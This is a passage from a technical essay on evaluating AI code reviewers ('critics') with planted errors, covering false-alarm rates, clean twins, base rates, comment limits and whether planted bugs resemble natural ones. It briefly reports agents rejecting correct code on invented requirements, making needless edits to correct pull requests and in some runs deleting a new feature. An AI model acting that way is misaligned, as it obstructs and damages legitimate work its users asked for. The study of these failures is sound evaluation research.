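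Planting more errors would narrow the interval, and a careful reviewer could remove the false alarms. But the estimate also assumes that planted and natural errors are equally easy for this critic to find, and neither step would correct it if natural errors were harder. If the critic's recall on natural errors were 0.5, the total would be 30 / 0.5 = 60, and 30 would remain undiscovered instead of 10. The counts can't show whether the assumption holds, because the critic could find 15 planted errors and 30 natural ones whether the program had 40 natural errors or 60.

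## Measuring false alarms alongside recall

A critic that objects to every line of a program, and lists everything that could be wrong with each, will have a recall of 100%. But its review is useless, because the programmer still has to check every line herself. False alarms don't lower recall, so an evaluator also has to measure how often a critic reports problems that aren't there.

The list of planted errors isn't enough to calculate this figure. As Ben's comments on `moving_average` showed, an unmatched comment may describe a natural error or be a false alarm. It may also make a correct but trivial point, such as asking for a clearer variable name. Dividing the number of matches by the number of comments counts all three against the critic. Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, scored critics this way after planting 150 errors in 30 pieces of model-written code and text. The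 study counted any finding that matched no planted error as a false alarm, even if it correctly identified an existing defect.

This can make precision look far too low. *PROBE* (Paina, Müller and colleagues, 2026) asked models to search 20 software projects for bugs and compared their findings with 2,457 bugs that the maintainers fixed over the following 18 months. At most 8.1% of any model's findings matched the list, but a panel of models confirmed 84% of a sample of the unmatched findings as real bugs. The researchers estimate that even a critic that reported exactly the bugs maintainers would fix within five to ten years would have a precision of only 26% to 47% against the list.

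An evaluator can get around the problem by giving critics correct work to review, having people check the unmatched comments, or limiting how many comments a critic may make.

### Clean twins

The critic reviews the version without the planted error, the clean twin, in a separate session without being told which version it has. If the twin is correct, every problem the critic reports in it is a false alarm. The evaluator can also count the pairs in which the critic rejects the faulty version and accepts the twin, a measure on which a critic that rejects everything scores zero.

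Mahmud's 114 pairs of hardware modules show how much recall can hide. Most of the faults were natural, but that makes no difference to how often a reviewer rejects a correct module. These are five of the twelve models:

| Reviewer | Bugs missed | Correct modules rejected | Pairs with both right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 3.5% | 1.8% | 94.7% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.0% | 13.2% | 86.8% |
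| GPT-5.4 | 3.5% | 28.9% | 69.3% |
| GPT-4.1 | 1.8% | 58.8% | 40.4% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 26.3% | 41.2% | 36.0% |

Eleven of the twelve models missed at most 3.5% of the bugs, but false rejection rates ranged from 2% to 59%. Ranking by recall alone would have put GPT-4.1 above Claude Haiku 5.5.

Mahmud read the rejections and found that reviewers had misapplied the rules of Verilog, objected to legal syntax, or invented requirements about timing and resets. Jin and Chen found similar mistakes in *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (2026), where five older models judged correct and buggy versions of more than 700 short Python programs. Nearly half of the reasons for rejecting correct code were broad claims that the logic was wrong, often without an input that would show the error. Another 14% were requirements that the task never stated.

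The false-alarm rate also depends on what the evaluator asks for. When Jin and Chen asked GPT-4o only for a yes or no, it rejected 26% of the correct programs in one set. When they also asked it to explain each rejection and fix the code, it rejected 73%. The number of buggy programs it accepted fell from four to zero, so anyone measuring only recall would have thought the longer prompt was better.

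Their prompts asked for the verdict before the explanation, which may be part of the problem. Mahmud put the explanation first and told reviewers to trace the circuit step by step. GPT-4.1 then rejected 19.3% of correct modules instead of 58.8%, but missed 8.8% of the bugs instead of 1.8%. Asking for the same tracing after the verdict did not help.

Agents that can edit code may act on a false alarm by changing correct code. *Fixed or Deleted?* (2026) tested this by asking agents to review and fix five pull requests that were already correct, with 25 runs per model. Claude Haiku 4.5 made unnecessary edits in 64% of runs and Claude Sonnet 5.5 in all of them. Claude Fable 5.1 made unnecessary edits in 20 runs and deleted the new feature in the other five. Five pull requests are very few, and an instruction to "fix" a change suggests that something is wrong with it. But if a critic is tested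 only on faulty work, this behavior could go unnoticed.

Giving every faulty version its own correct twin doubles the number of reviews. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026), which plants errors in scientific papers, requires fewer reviews because it uses one clean copy for every three altered ones. Making sure that the twins are correct takes more work than the extra reviews.

### How common errors are

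Clean twins give the rate at which a critic flags correct work, but its users care about how many of its flags are right. That also depends on how common errors are. If a share *π* of the items are faulty, and the critic flags a share *R* of the faulty items and a share *F* of the correct ones, then

share of flags that are right = *πR* / (*πR* + (1 − *π*)*F*).

Suppose a critic has a recall of 95% and rejects 20% of correct items. Here is what happens when it reviews 1,000 items:

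| | Half are faulty | A tenth are faulty |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty items flagged | 475 of 500 | 95 of 100 |
| Correct items flagged | 100 of 500 | 180 of 900 |
| Flags that are right | 475 of 575 (83%) | 95 of 275 (35%) |

The critic is equally good in both columns, but in the second it has fewer errors to find and more correct items it could wrongly reject. If every faulty item in a test set has a correct twin, half the set is faulty, so the share of flags that are right will be higher than in a project where errors are rarer. To keep 83% of its flags right when a tenth of the items are faulty, this critic would have to cut its false rejections from 20% to about 2%.

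On Mahmud's pairs, 98% of Claude Haiku 5.5's flags and 77% of GPT-5.4's were on buggy modules. If only a tenth of the modules were buggy and the error rates stayed the same, those figures would fall to 86% for Claude Haiku 5.5 and 27% for GPT-5.4.

The 86% is uncertain because Claude Haiku 5.5 rejected only two of the 114 correct modules. The Wilson interval for its false-rejection rate is 0.5% to 6.2%, and at the upper end only 63% of its flags would be right. When errors are rare, a small change in the false-rejection rate has a large effect on the share of flags that are right, so an evaluator may need many more clean items than faulty ones.

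### Checking the unmatched comments

A verdict on a whole program is either right or wrong, but a written critique can contain several comments of different quality. To measure the precision of the comments, somebody has to check the unmatched ones against the code. *SWE-PRBench* (2026) sorts review comments into confirmed, plausible and fabricated. A plausible comment is factually correct and raises a reasonable concern, but doesn't match anything a human reviewer said. A fabricated comment might describe a bug that doesn't exist or refer to code that isn't there. An evaluator should probably divide the plausible comments further, since they could include both reports of serious natural errors and minor suggestions.

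She can check a random sample of the unmatched comments instead of reading them all. Suppose a critic makes 400 comments, of which 130 each match a different planted error. She checks a random 90 of the remaining 270 and finds 36 natural errors, 18 correct but trivial points and 36 false alarms. Scaling up to all 270 gives about 108 natural errors, 54 trivial points and 108 false alarms. The critic's precision is then about 60%, or 73% if trivial points count as real problems. Counting only the matches as correct would have given 32.5%.

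This takes expert time, and Pereira and colleagues found that experts often disagree about whether a comment is worth making. Paina and colleagues used a panel of models instead. Two models judged each finding, and two others took over if the first two disagreed. Each judge was told to demonstrate the bug by running the code on a realistic input. People who graded 180 of the findings without seeing the panel's verdicts agreed with it on 93% of those that both they and the panel could decide. The panel confirmed 64% to 73% of the findings from three of the nine critics it checked, and 89% to 95% of those from the other six.

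An evaluator can add confirmed natural errors to the list of known errors for the next critic. *AACR-Bench* (2026) combines human reviewers' comments with expert-verified comments from models, 1,505 in total across 200 pull requests. But Yang and colleagues point out that errors found by models can't show how critics do on errors that models miss. The list may also never be complete. In *CodeReviewBench*, Zhang, Oozeer and colleagues (2026) report that repeated searches of the same 50 pull requests kept finding real issues that earlier searches had missed. An evaluator who adds natural errors to her list should therefore still report recall on the planted ones separately.

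### Limiting the number of comments

A limit on comments stops a critic from flooding the review, and nobody has to judge the unmatched ones. Yang and colleagues had agents rank their findings by severity, then measured how often the known bug was among the first one, three, five or ten. For bugs that human reviewers had caught before the merge, two of the models compare as follows:

| Model | Top 1 | Top 3 | Top 5 | Top 10 | Average number of comments |
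|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 48.3% | 71.2% | 79.6% | 86.0% | 5.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 47.8% | 62.5% | 64.7% | 65.7% | 2.7 |

The models are almost level when limited to one comment and 20 points apart when allowed ten. A high limit favors the model that writes more, but a low one excludes the additional bugs it finds. An evaluator should set the limit to the number of comments a user would read, or report results at several limits, as Yang and colleagues did.

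The limit caps the number of false alarms but doesn't measure it. Under a limit of five comments, a critic that makes one correct comment and four false ones gets the same score as a critic that makes only the correct comment. A fixed limit is also unsuitable for programs with different numbers of planted errors. If a program has five errors and the critic may make only three comments, each about one error, the critic's recall can't exceed 60%.

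### Moving along the trade-off

In the CriticGPT work, longer critiques tended to leave out fewer serious problems but contain more nitpicks and invented bugs. McAleese and colleagues developed a method called Force Sampling Beam Search to control this balance without retraining the critic.

It relies on a *reward model*, a second model trained to predict how people would rank critiques overall. In CriticGPT's format, each comment follows a quotation from the answer, called a highlight. The search works like this:

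1. The software writes the marker that opens a highlight, which forces the critic to quote something and comment on it. The critic writes four different continuations.
2. The reward model scores them, and the software keeps the best two.
3. The software adds a new opening marker to each of these, forcing the critic to raise another problem. The critic writes four continuations of each, and the software again keeps the best two.
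4. After four rounds in total, the software chooses among all 28 critiques produced along the way (four in the first round and eight in each of the others).

It picks the critique with the highest value of

reward model's score + length modifier × number of highlights.

Suppose one critique has two highlights and a reward score of 1.0, and another has five highlights and a score of 0.4. If a length modifier of 0.1 is added for each highlight, the totals are 1.2 and 0.9, so the short critique ranks higher. With a modifier of 0.3, the totals are 1.6 and 1.9, and the long one ranks higher. McAleese and colleagues tried four settings, which gave CriticGPT an average of two, three, four or five highlights, and used the four-highlight setting for most of their results.

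"LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs" measured the trade-off between comprehensiveness and spurious claims on natural bugs that annotators had already reported. Raising the search's length modifier made critiques more comprehensive but added spurious claims. Without the search, CriticGPT was more cautious and could be less comprehensive than ChatGPT. The search also made ChatGPT's critiques more comprehensive, but no setting gave it high precision. The search doesn't run the code, so it can leave out false claims only if the reward model gives them low scores.

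When contractors edited CriticGPT's critiques, often by deleting comments, the results combined comprehensiveness and accuracy better than the model alone did at any setting. McAleese and colleagues still described the absolute rate of nitpicks and invented bugs as quite high. They also didn't know which setting would be best for training ChatGPT, because finding out would have required collecting separate training data for each one.

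### OpenAI's deployed reviewer

For the code reviewer that OpenAI put into daily use, Trębacz and colleagues deliberately gave up some recall in exchange for higher precision. They argued that programmers will bypass a reviewer that is too noisy, however many bugs it can find. A comment should be worth more than it costs, so they wanted findings that maximize

*P*(correct) × *C*<sub>saved</sub> − *C*<sub>human verification</sub> − *P*(incorrect) × *C*<sub>false alarm</sub>.

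The first term is the chance that the comment is right multiplied by the harm it would prevent. The others are the effort of checking the comment and the expected harm if it is wrong. For example, suppose checking takes 5 minutes and a false alarm wastes another 10. A comment about a bug that would waste 20 minutes is worth making if it is more than 50% likely to be right. The critic in the earlier example meets that threshold when half the items are faulty and 83% of its flags are right, but not when a tenth are faulty and only 35% are right. If the bug would waste an hour, the threshold falls to about 21%, and the critic meets it in both cases. A comment about a typo that would waste two minutes is never worth making, even if it is certain to be right.

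Users will differ in how they weigh false alarms against missed problems, so Trębacz and colleagues let them adjust the balance through written instructions. The instructions tested ranged from reporting only the most critical and certain problems to reporting as many findings as possible. The researchers accept over-sensitivity in the automatic checks used to train models that write code, because catching mistakes matters more there than avoiding false alarms.

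Once the reviewer was in use, authors changed their code in response to 52.7% of its comments. This isn't quite its precision, because an author may ignore a correct comment or act on a trivial one. Zhang and colleagues use the same signal to rank commercial reviewers, and found that it correlated reasonably well (0.69) with experts' judgments of comments from 11 tools. They had to leave out more than half of the pull requests, though, because nobody did anything after the automatic review. (Most of the researchers work for the company that runs the ranking, and two work for companies whose tools are in it.)

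Trębacz and colleagues tested the reviewer with different computing budgets and found that cutting the budget reduced recall faster on model-written code than on human-written code. A larger budget mostly reduced false alarms and improved calibration, meaning how well the reviewer's confidence matched its accuracy. The test covered only issues that people had already confirmed, so a reviewer that used the extra budget to find five real bugs outside that set would have the same recall as one that invented five.

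## Testing whether planted errors resemble natural ones

Even if an evaluator matches critiques to planted errors carefully and counts false alarms correctly, the score measures only how well the critic finds planted errors. Whether it also applies to natural errors depends on how closely the planted ones resemble them. Resemblance can mean several things, and each needs its own test.

| Claim about planted and natural errors | How to test it | What it would justify |
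|---|---|---|
| They look alike | Ask experts which errors somebody planted | Assuming that critics don't recognise planted errors by their appearance |
| They are equally hard to find | Measure the same critic's recall on both | Using recall on planted errors as a forecast |
| They rank critics in the same order | Test several critics on both | Choosing a critic by its score on planted errors |

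A planted error can look natural and still be too easy to find. Programmers sometimes write `>` where they need `>=`, and an evaluator can plant an identical error. But the programmer has probably reread her code, run it and fixed the slips she noticed, so the ones that remain tend to be harder to spot. Planted errors haven't gone through this filter. Even if they are too easy, they can still give the right ranking of critics. If every critic finds 20 percentage points more of the planted errors than of the natural ones, scores on planted errors are a poor forecast of scores on natural ones, but the ranking is the same.

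### Evidence from software testing

Engineers who use mutants to judge test suites rely on a similar assumption, that a suite good at catching mutants is also good at catching real faults. In *Are Mutants a Valid Substitute for Real Faults in Software Testing?*, Just, Jalali and colleagues (2014) tested this assumption on five Java programs totaling 321,000 lines of code. They found 1,179 candidate bug fixes in the programs' histories, then dropped those that didn't compile, those whose fault no test reproduced, and those whose fix they couldn't separate from other changes. They compared the remaining 357 real faults with 230,000 mutants.

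For each fault, Just and colleagues compared two versions of the developers' test suite that differed only in the test that exposes the fault. If that test also catches mutants that the rest of the suite misses, the fault is *coupled* to those mutants. A developer who had written tests to catch the mutants might well have caught the fault too. The researchers found coupling for 73% of the faults. Coupling another 10% would have required new or stronger mutation rules, and the researchers considered the remaining 17% an inherent limitation of the method. For example, a rule that changes one operator probably couldn't imitate a programmer's choice of the wrong algorithm.

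Just and colleagues also generated 35,141 test suites with automatic tools. Suites that caught more mutants tended to be better at catching real faults, even after the researchers accounted for how much of the code each suite ran. This supports choosing the suite that catches more mutants, but it doesn't mean a suite that catches 80% of mutants will catch 80% of real faults. The sample of real faults is also selective, because it contains only those that developers had found and could reproduce with a test.

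Petrović, Ivanković and colleagues (2021), in *Does mutation testing improve testing practices?*, studied almost 15 million mutants at Google. When programmers there submit a change for review, they see some mutants of the new code that their tests fail to catch. The researchers found that programmers who saw more mutants wrote more tests, and that fewer of the later mutants went uncaught.

The 15 million mutants provide the evidence about programmers' habits, and their number shouldn't be mistaken for the number of real faults examined. To study real faults, the researchers used a separate collection of past fixes to high-priority bugs. They checked whether the system, if it had analysed the change that introduced a bug, would have reported a surviving mutant that the tests written for the fix later caught. They concluded that mutants are coupled with real faults that matter in practice,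 which agrees with the Java study.

Another way to compare a planted fault with a real one is to see which tests fail. *Vulnerability Mimicking Mutants* (2023) uses a measure called the Ochiai coefficient:

similarity = tests that fail on both / √(tests that fail on the planted fault × tests that fail on the real one).

Suppose a real fault makes four tests fail, a planted one makes nine fail, and three tests fail in both cases. The similarity is then 3/√(4 × 9), or 0.5. A value of 1 means that exactly the same tests fail. *IBIR* (2020) describes a tool that uses bug reports to guide where it injects faults. For more than half of the real faults it targeted, the best of its 100 attempts had a similarity above 0.5, but many of the others had little in common with the real fault. Ordinary mutation did significantly worse with the same number of attempts.

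None of this shows how hard a fault is to find by reading. In `moving_average`, deleting the `+ 1` makes the function leave out the last mean. An evaluator could get the same effect by keeping the `+ 1` and ending the function with `return means[:-1]`. For any window of 1 or more, the two versions return the same results, so they would fail the same tests. But a reader would probably notice immediately that the second version drops a result, whereas finding the missing `+ 1` takes some counting.

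In the Google data, Petrović and colleagues found that tests usually catch either all the mutants on a line or none of them. Readers can't be expected to be this consistent. If someone changes `late > grace_days` in `overdue_fees` to `late < grace_days`, the function charges people for returning books on time, which looks wrong at a glance. Changing it to `late >= grace_days` looks reasonable until the reader checks the description. A good test suite would catch both mutants, but a hurried critic might catch only the first.

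Tests and critics also differ in how they detect omissions. A test that checks a requirement fails whether the programmer implemented it badly or forgot it. A critic who reads the code has a suspicious line to look at only if the programmer implemented the requirement badly. So the results for test suites are a reason to think that mutants can be useful, but researchers have to measure the effect on critics separately.

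### Bugs that look natural

*Precise Debugging Benchmark* tested whether experts could tell its planted bugs from natural ones. The researchers took 100 of their own model-planted bugs and 100 from DebugBench, matched by the number of bugs in the program and the kind of problem. Judges with more than five years of Python experience saw the programs in random order, with only the task description and the buggy code, and said whether each bug had occurred naturally or a language model had injected it. They were right 55.0% of the time, with a 95% interval of 48.1% to 61.7%. Because that interval includes 50%, the rate expected from guessing, the researchers found no evidence that experts could reliably tell the difference.

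The DebugBench bugs aren't natural, since GPT-4 planted them. Tian and colleagues told it which type of bug to add to each solution, and *Debugging with Open-Source Large Language Models* (2024), which used DebugBench to test other models, gives the same account. *Precise Debugging Benchmark* describes DebugBench as synthetic in one passage but as a product of mining historical bug fixes in another.

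The expert study is almost impossible to interpret because the DebugBench bugs were also planted. A judge who could recognize every planted bug would have labeled all 200 as injected. The answer key would have marked her right on the 100 new bugs and wrong on the 100 from DebugBench, for a score of 50%. A judge who guessed at random would also have scored about 50%. Knowing how often the judges answered "injected" would have helped to tell these cases apart, but the researchers report only the accuracy.

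The study suggests that experts can't easily tell bugs planted by newer models from bugs planted by GPT-4. To test whether planted bugs resemble natural ones, the researchers would need programs that people or models got wrong while trying to get them right. They could use the rejected submissions that Szalontai and colleagues collected from Project CodeNet. They would first have to put all the programs into the same layout, or the judges might recognise which collection a program came from by its layout instead of judging the bug.

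When they built DebugBench, Tian and colleagues checked its realism by comparing it with QuixBugs, a set of buggy programs from a programming competition called the Quixey Challenge. DebugBench had a counterpart for 11 of the 14 QuixBugs bug types. The other three were a wrong constant in a data structure, a missing function call and a missing line. The last two are omissions, which a model may be less likely to produce when asked to write a bug.

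They also showed GPT-4 and Claude 3 Sonnet pairs of bugs of the same type, one from each set, and asked which was likely to occur in the real world. Each model judged 420 pairs. GPT-4 chose the DebugBench bug 57.1% of the time and Claude 53.1%, and the researchers took this as a sign that realism was much less of a concern. But GPT-4 had written the DebugBench bugs, and Claude's preference is small enough to be due to chance. Bugs from a challenge aren't necessarily natural either. The mix of bug types also makes DebugBench look less realistic. Of its 4,253 programs, 761 contain a single syntax error, such as a missing colon or an unclosed bracket, which a programmer would normally learn about as soon as she tried to run the code, before anyone reviewed it.

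Another test is to count how many real faults a planting method could produce. *Real Faults in Deep Learning Fault Benchmarks* (2024) did this with DeepCrime, a mutation tool for programs that train neural networks. Existing mutation rules could fully reproduce only 20% of the faults in the benchmarks. The figure rises to 43% without two datasets that are a poor match for the tool. One consists of errors in array shapes, for which no rule exists, and the other uses a software library that DeepCrime doesn't support. Even 43% is a generous estimate, because it counts every fault that some rule could produce, however rarely the tool would do so in practice.

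### Recall on planted and natural errors

McAleese and colleagues compared the bugs that contractors inserted with the bugs that annotators had flagged in ChatGPT's own code. The inserted bugs were more severe on average and harder for people, whose critiques more often left out a clear and severe problem. These results contradict the usual worry that planted errors are too easy.

The natural bugs were skewed toward easy ones, though, because a person had already noticed every one of them. If ChatGPT made equal numbers of easy and hard bugs, and annotators noticed 90% of the easy ones and 20% of the hard ones, easy bugs would make up 82% of the detected set. Meanwhile, the contractors' check against a critic had removed many of the easy inserted bugs. Both kinds of filtering make inserted bugs look harder relative to natural ones, so the comparison doesn't show whether they are harder in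 general. McAleese and colleagues list the difference between inserted bugs and natural model errors as a key limitation of their work.

Mahmud's hardware benchmark avoids part of this problem, because a circuit simulator found the natural bugs and no reader had to notice them first. For 42 designs, he had the correct module, a failed attempt at it by a language model, and a mutant made by changing a single operator, condition or constant. Twelve models reviewed all of them:

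| | Natural bugs | Mutants |
|---|---|---|
| Bugs missed | 28 of 504 (5.6%) | 9 of 504 (1.8%) |
| Correct modules rejected | 22% | 21% |

Both conditions used the same correct modules, and the models rejected them about equally often in each, so the models hadn't become stricter when reviewing mutants. Mahmud suggests that a mutant is easier to catch because it changes one visible symbol, while a model's own bug is part of code that the model generated to look right.

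The 504 judgements aren't independent, because they come from only 42 designs, each reviewed by twelve models. If a bug is misleading, several models will probably miss it. Three bugs, each missed by nine or ten models, could account for all 28 misses. Mahmud reports *p* < 0.001, but the test pools the models and treats every judgement as independent. A bootstrap that resamples whole designs would give a better estimate of the uncertainty.

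Llama 3.3 70B accounts for nine of the 28 missed natural bugs and four of the nine missed mutants. Without it, the gap remains, with the other eleven models missing 19 natural bugs and five mutants, each out of 462. Ten of the twelve models missed more natural bugs than mutants, one missed the same number of each, and one missed more mutants. But all twelve reviewed the same 42 designs, so their results can't show what would happen on other designs. Mutants are probably easier for these models to catch, though the true ratio of misses could be quite far from three to one.

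How easily models catch a mutant also depends on the mutation rule. In Mahmud's full set of 50 mutants, the models missed the bug in ten of 600 reviews, and six of those misses came from one rule, which swaps the two outcomes of a conditional expression. Models missed these swaps 5.0% of the time, nearly as often as they missed natural bugs on the matched designs. They missed mutants with a swapped operator only once in 168 reviews. Each rule covers few designs, so these rates are rough, but mutants may seem easier than natural bugs partly because of the choice of rules.

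### The fall from 0.847 to 0.066

Kumar and colleagues report a far larger gap. They measured F1, which combines precision *P* and recall *R* as 2*PR*/(*P* + *R*) and is low if either is low. Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 0.847 on their 100 planted bugs and 0.066 on 50 real pull requests, and the four other models fell at least as steeply. The researchers concluded that evaluations on planted bugs alone may overstate ability by a factor of up to twelve. However, the two sets differed in much more than the origin of their bugs.

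The planted changes had a median length of five lines, and the real ones 117. Kumar and colleagues call size the dominant predictor of performance, since Haiku's F1 was 0.657 on changes of under 10 lines and 0.043 on those of over 150. But all 100 planted changes were 40 lines or shorter, so only two of the 102 changes under 50 lines were real pull requests, and the 48 larger changes were all real. These data therefore can't separate the effect of size from that of origin.

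The answer keys also differed. The software recorded exactly what it had changed when it planted a bug, but for the real pull requests, which were bug fixes, it treated each place where the fix removed or changed code as the location of a bug. Programmers often tidy other code while fixing a bug, and the researchers acknowledge that some entries may be such tidying. One bug can also require edits in several places. On the full set, Haiku had 92 hits and 244 misses, for a total of 336. If each planted case has one known error, roughly 236 of these belong to the 50 real pull requests, or nearly five each. A critic that explained a bug perfectly in one comment might then get credit for only one entry in five.

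There is a more basic uncertainty about what the models were looking at. Suppose a programmer fixed a bug in `shipping_cost` with this change:

```diff
-    if weight > 3:
+    if weight > 2:
```

The change replaces a faulty line with a correct one, so a good reviewer should approve it. But the answer key lists a bug at that line, so the approval counts as a miss. To test whether a critic can find the bug, the evaluator has to reverse the change so that it introduces the bug. Kumar and colleagues do not say whether they did this. If they showed the models the original fixes, a score near zero is roughly what a perfect reviewer would get.

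Another result in the same study suggests that the scoring method strongly affects the results. The researchers also ran Haiku on a separate benchmark of 50 real pull requests, for which people had selected 136 comments that a good review should make. Haiku's recall was 41.2% and its precision was 32.6%, giving an F1 of 0.364, more than five times the 0.066 it scored on the first set of real pull requests. The projects and the judge also differed, so the answer key may not explain the whole increase, but the use of real code clearly isn't enough to explain a score as low as 0.066.

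Even 36.4% is well below 84.7%, and planted bugs in tiny changes are probably easier to find. Part of the remaining gap may come from scoring, because a critic loses precision when it reports a real problem that isn't among the 136 comments. It would be fairer to plant bugs in real pull requests of the same length as those with natural bugs, and have people write the answer key for both. Any difference in recall would then be much easier to attribute to the bugs themselves.

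### Choosing the same critic

An evaluator who only wants to know which critic is best can tolerate a difference in difficulty between planted and natural errors, as long as it affects every critic alike. In the OpenAI experiments, models and people ranked in the same order on both kinds of bugs, but the margin changed. Raters preferred CriticGPT's critiques to the contractors' more than 80% of the time on inserted bugs and 63% of the time on detected ones. Someone who had seen only the inserted bugs would have expected the model to have a much bigger advantage.

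The ranking of CriticGPT and ChatGPT was less stable across the two kinds of bug. Without its search procedure, CriticGPT could be less comprehensive than ChatGPT on detected bugs, yet it missed fewer of the inserted ones. These results aren't directly comparable, because McAleese and colleagues measured whether a critique left out anything serious for detected bugs, and whether it included one specified bug for inserted ones. They also attribute part of the difference to CriticGPT being trained with less computing power. Still, a test made of inserted bugs would hardly penalise CriticGPT for tending to leave out the types of error that contractors rarely inserted, and those omissions would matter to a user with a different mix of bugs.

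Mahmud's figures give little support for ranking critics by mutants. The twelve models rank in nearly the same order by accuracy on the 42 designs whether the bugs are natural or mutants, with a rank correlation of about 0.95 (1 would be a perfect match). However, half of the modules in each test are the same correct ones, and most of the models' mistakes were rejections of those modules, so the two rankings were bound to be similar whatever the bugs were like.

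Ranking the models only by missed bugs removes the overlap but leaves very little data. Gemini 3.8 Flash missed no natural bugs and one mutant, while o4-mini missed three natural bugs and no mutants. The two models therefore rank in opposite orders on the two lists, but with 42 bugs per list that could easily be luck.

The five models that Kumar and colleagues tested changed places more dramatically:

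| Model | F1, planted bugs | F1, real pull requests | Comments per real pull request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.847 | 0.066 | 2.0 |
| Minimax M2.7 | 0.804 | 0.007 | 0.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.796 | 0.050 | 1.1 |
| GLM-5 Turbo | 0.774 | 0.008 | 0.1 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 0.753 | 0.038 | 0.9 |

Minimax fell from second to last, and GPT-5.4 mini rose from last to third. The ranking on real pull requests almost exactly matches the ranking by number of comments written. GLM-5 Turbo made about one comment for every ten pull requests, so it had almost no chance of scoring. Some models may give up on long changes, which a test with five-line changes would not reveal. The real test, with its unreliable answer key, could also have mostly rewarded models for writing more. However, Haiku beat Sonnet on the planted bugs, on both sets of real pull requests, and with two different judges.

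The best evidence so far that planted errors produce correct rankings comes from test suites. To get similar evidence for critics, researchers would have to test many critics on planted and natural errors from the same projects, rank them on each set by recall alone, and compare the two rankings. The clean work that both tests share would be left out.

### Reweighting by error type

Planted errors may give a misleading score simply because the inserter produced too many of one type. An evaluator can correct for this if she has recorded the type of each planted error and knows how common each type is among natural ones. She multiplies the critic's recall on each type by that type's share of natural errors and adds up the results:

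| | Recall | Share of planted errors | Share of natural errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boundary errors | 0.9 | 70% | 30% |
| Missing requirements | 0.4 | 30% | 70% |
| **Overall recall** | | **0.75** | **0.55** |

On the planted mix, recall is 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.75. On the natural mix, it is 0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.4 = 0.55. The critic is the same in both cases, so the 20-point difference comes entirely from the mix.

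Reweighting can also change which critic has the higher recall. Suppose a second critic finds 70% of boundary errors and 60% of missing requirements. Its recall is 0.67 on the planted mix, eight points behind the first critic, but 0.63 on the natural mix, eight points ahead. An evaluator who reported only the overall score on planted errors would recommend the first critic, even though the second finds more of the natural errors.

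The corrected figure is less precise. If the evaluator planted 200 errors, 140 of them boundary errors and 60 missing requirements, the uncorrected recall of 75% has a margin of about five points either way. The margin for the corrected 55% is about nine points, because that figure depends mostly on the 60 missing requirements. If she had planted 60 boundary errors and 140 missing requirements instead, the margin would have been about six points. An evaluator who finds out the natural mix before planting errors can match it and get a more precise estimate.

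The natural mix is itself an estimate. If she sorts 50 natural errors and 35 are missing requirements, their true share could plausibly be anywhere from 56% to 81%. Recall on natural errors would then lie between about 50% and 62%, even if she knew the critic's recall on each type exactly. If she takes the 50 errors from a project's record of fixed bugs, she will also undercount the types people tend to overlook, which may be the ones she most needs a critic to find.

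Reweighting cannot estimate recall on a type of error that nobody planted. Suppose a fifth of natural errors are timing faults, which appear only when two operations run at the same moment, and the planted set has none. If the critic's recall on the other four-fifths is 55%, its overall recall could be anything from 44%, if it misses every timing fault, to 64%, if it finds them all. The same limit applies to other differences between the sets, such as the length of the change. Kumar and colleagues planted no bugs in changes of more than 40 lines, so they could not reweight their planted-bug results to represent the long pull requests.

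Reweighting also assumes that planted and natural errors of the same type are equally hard to find. An inserter can create a missing requirement by deleting the lines that check for an empty list, which may leave behind an unused variable or an error message that nothing triggers. A programmer who never thought of empty lists leaves no such traces. If the critic finds 40% of the planted omissions but 25% of the natural ones, its recall on the natural mix is about 45%, not the 55% that reweighting gives. Finer types might separate some of the easy cases from the hard ones, but the evaluator would still have to test the critic on natural omissions to discover the gap.

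## Choosing between human and model inserters

In 2024, McAleese and colleagues suggested training models to insert bugs instead of paying people to do it. They thought it quite plausible that a *tampering model*, a language model prompted or trained to insert errors, could write subtly wrong code that was closer to ChatGPT's usual mistakes than the contractors' bugs were, but they left the experiment to others.

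Researchers have since trained several models to insert errors, but have mostly tested whether the errors are hard to find or do any damage. *Hide and Seek with LLMs* (2025) trained a small model to write wrong solutions to math problems while a second model learned to diagnose them. Five other models had more trouble correcting these errors than errors from models trained in two simpler ways. *SPC* (2025) trained a model to turn a correct step of a solution into a wrong one. The researchers accepted a wrong step only if the model that had written the solution never reached the right answer from it, but did at least 75% of the time from the correct step. Neither test shows whether a model trying to solve the problem would have made the same error.

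A proper test of the conjecture would compare errors planted by a model, errors planted by people and errors a model makes naturally, all on the same tasks. The two most useful comparisons so far each cover only part of this.

### Hand-planted faults and mutants

Andrews, Briand and Labiche (2005) compared people with mutation rules in *Is Mutation an Appropriate Tool for Testing Experiments?*, using eight C programs. The largest, Space, came from the European Space Agency and had 5,905 lines and 38 real faults. The other seven, the Siemens programs, had 137 to 513 lines each. Ten people had planted faults in these seven by hand, trying to make the faults as realistic as possible.

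The researchers created mutants of all eight programs by changing constants, swapping operators, negating conditions and deleting statements. For each program, they drew 5,000 random suites of 100 tests and measured the average share of mutants and faults that a suite caught.

| Program | Faults | Mutants caught | Faults caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Space | 38 real | 75% | 77% |
| Replace | 32 planted | 93% | 67% |
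| Printtokens | 7 planted | 97% | 63% |
| Printtokens2 | 10 planted | 99% | 93% |
| Schedule | 9 planted | 96% | 66% |
| Schedule2 | 10 planted | 96% | 63% |
| Tcas | 41 planted | 90% | 79% |
| Totinfo | 23 planted | 99% | 89% |

In Space, the test suites caught mutants and real faults at almost the same rate. In the Siemens programs, their detection rate was 6 to 34 percentage points lower for hand-planted faults than for mutants. The average real fault in Space made 14% of the available tests fail, compared with 3.5% for the average hand-planted fault. Andrews and colleagues concluded that mutants behave like real faults and that hand-planted faults seem harder to detect.

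The conclusion about mutants is based on one program. The conclusion about people is weaker, because no program had both real and hand-planted faults, and because the creators of the Siemens set had filtered its faults. They discarded about 38% of the proposed faults because 350 or more tests caught them, and another 18% because they were too hard to catch. The remaining faults were bound to be fairly hard to catch, whoever had written them. Andrews and colleagues pointed out that researchers could get hard mutants the same way, by dropping the ones that many tests catch.

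### The same tasks with four sources of bugs

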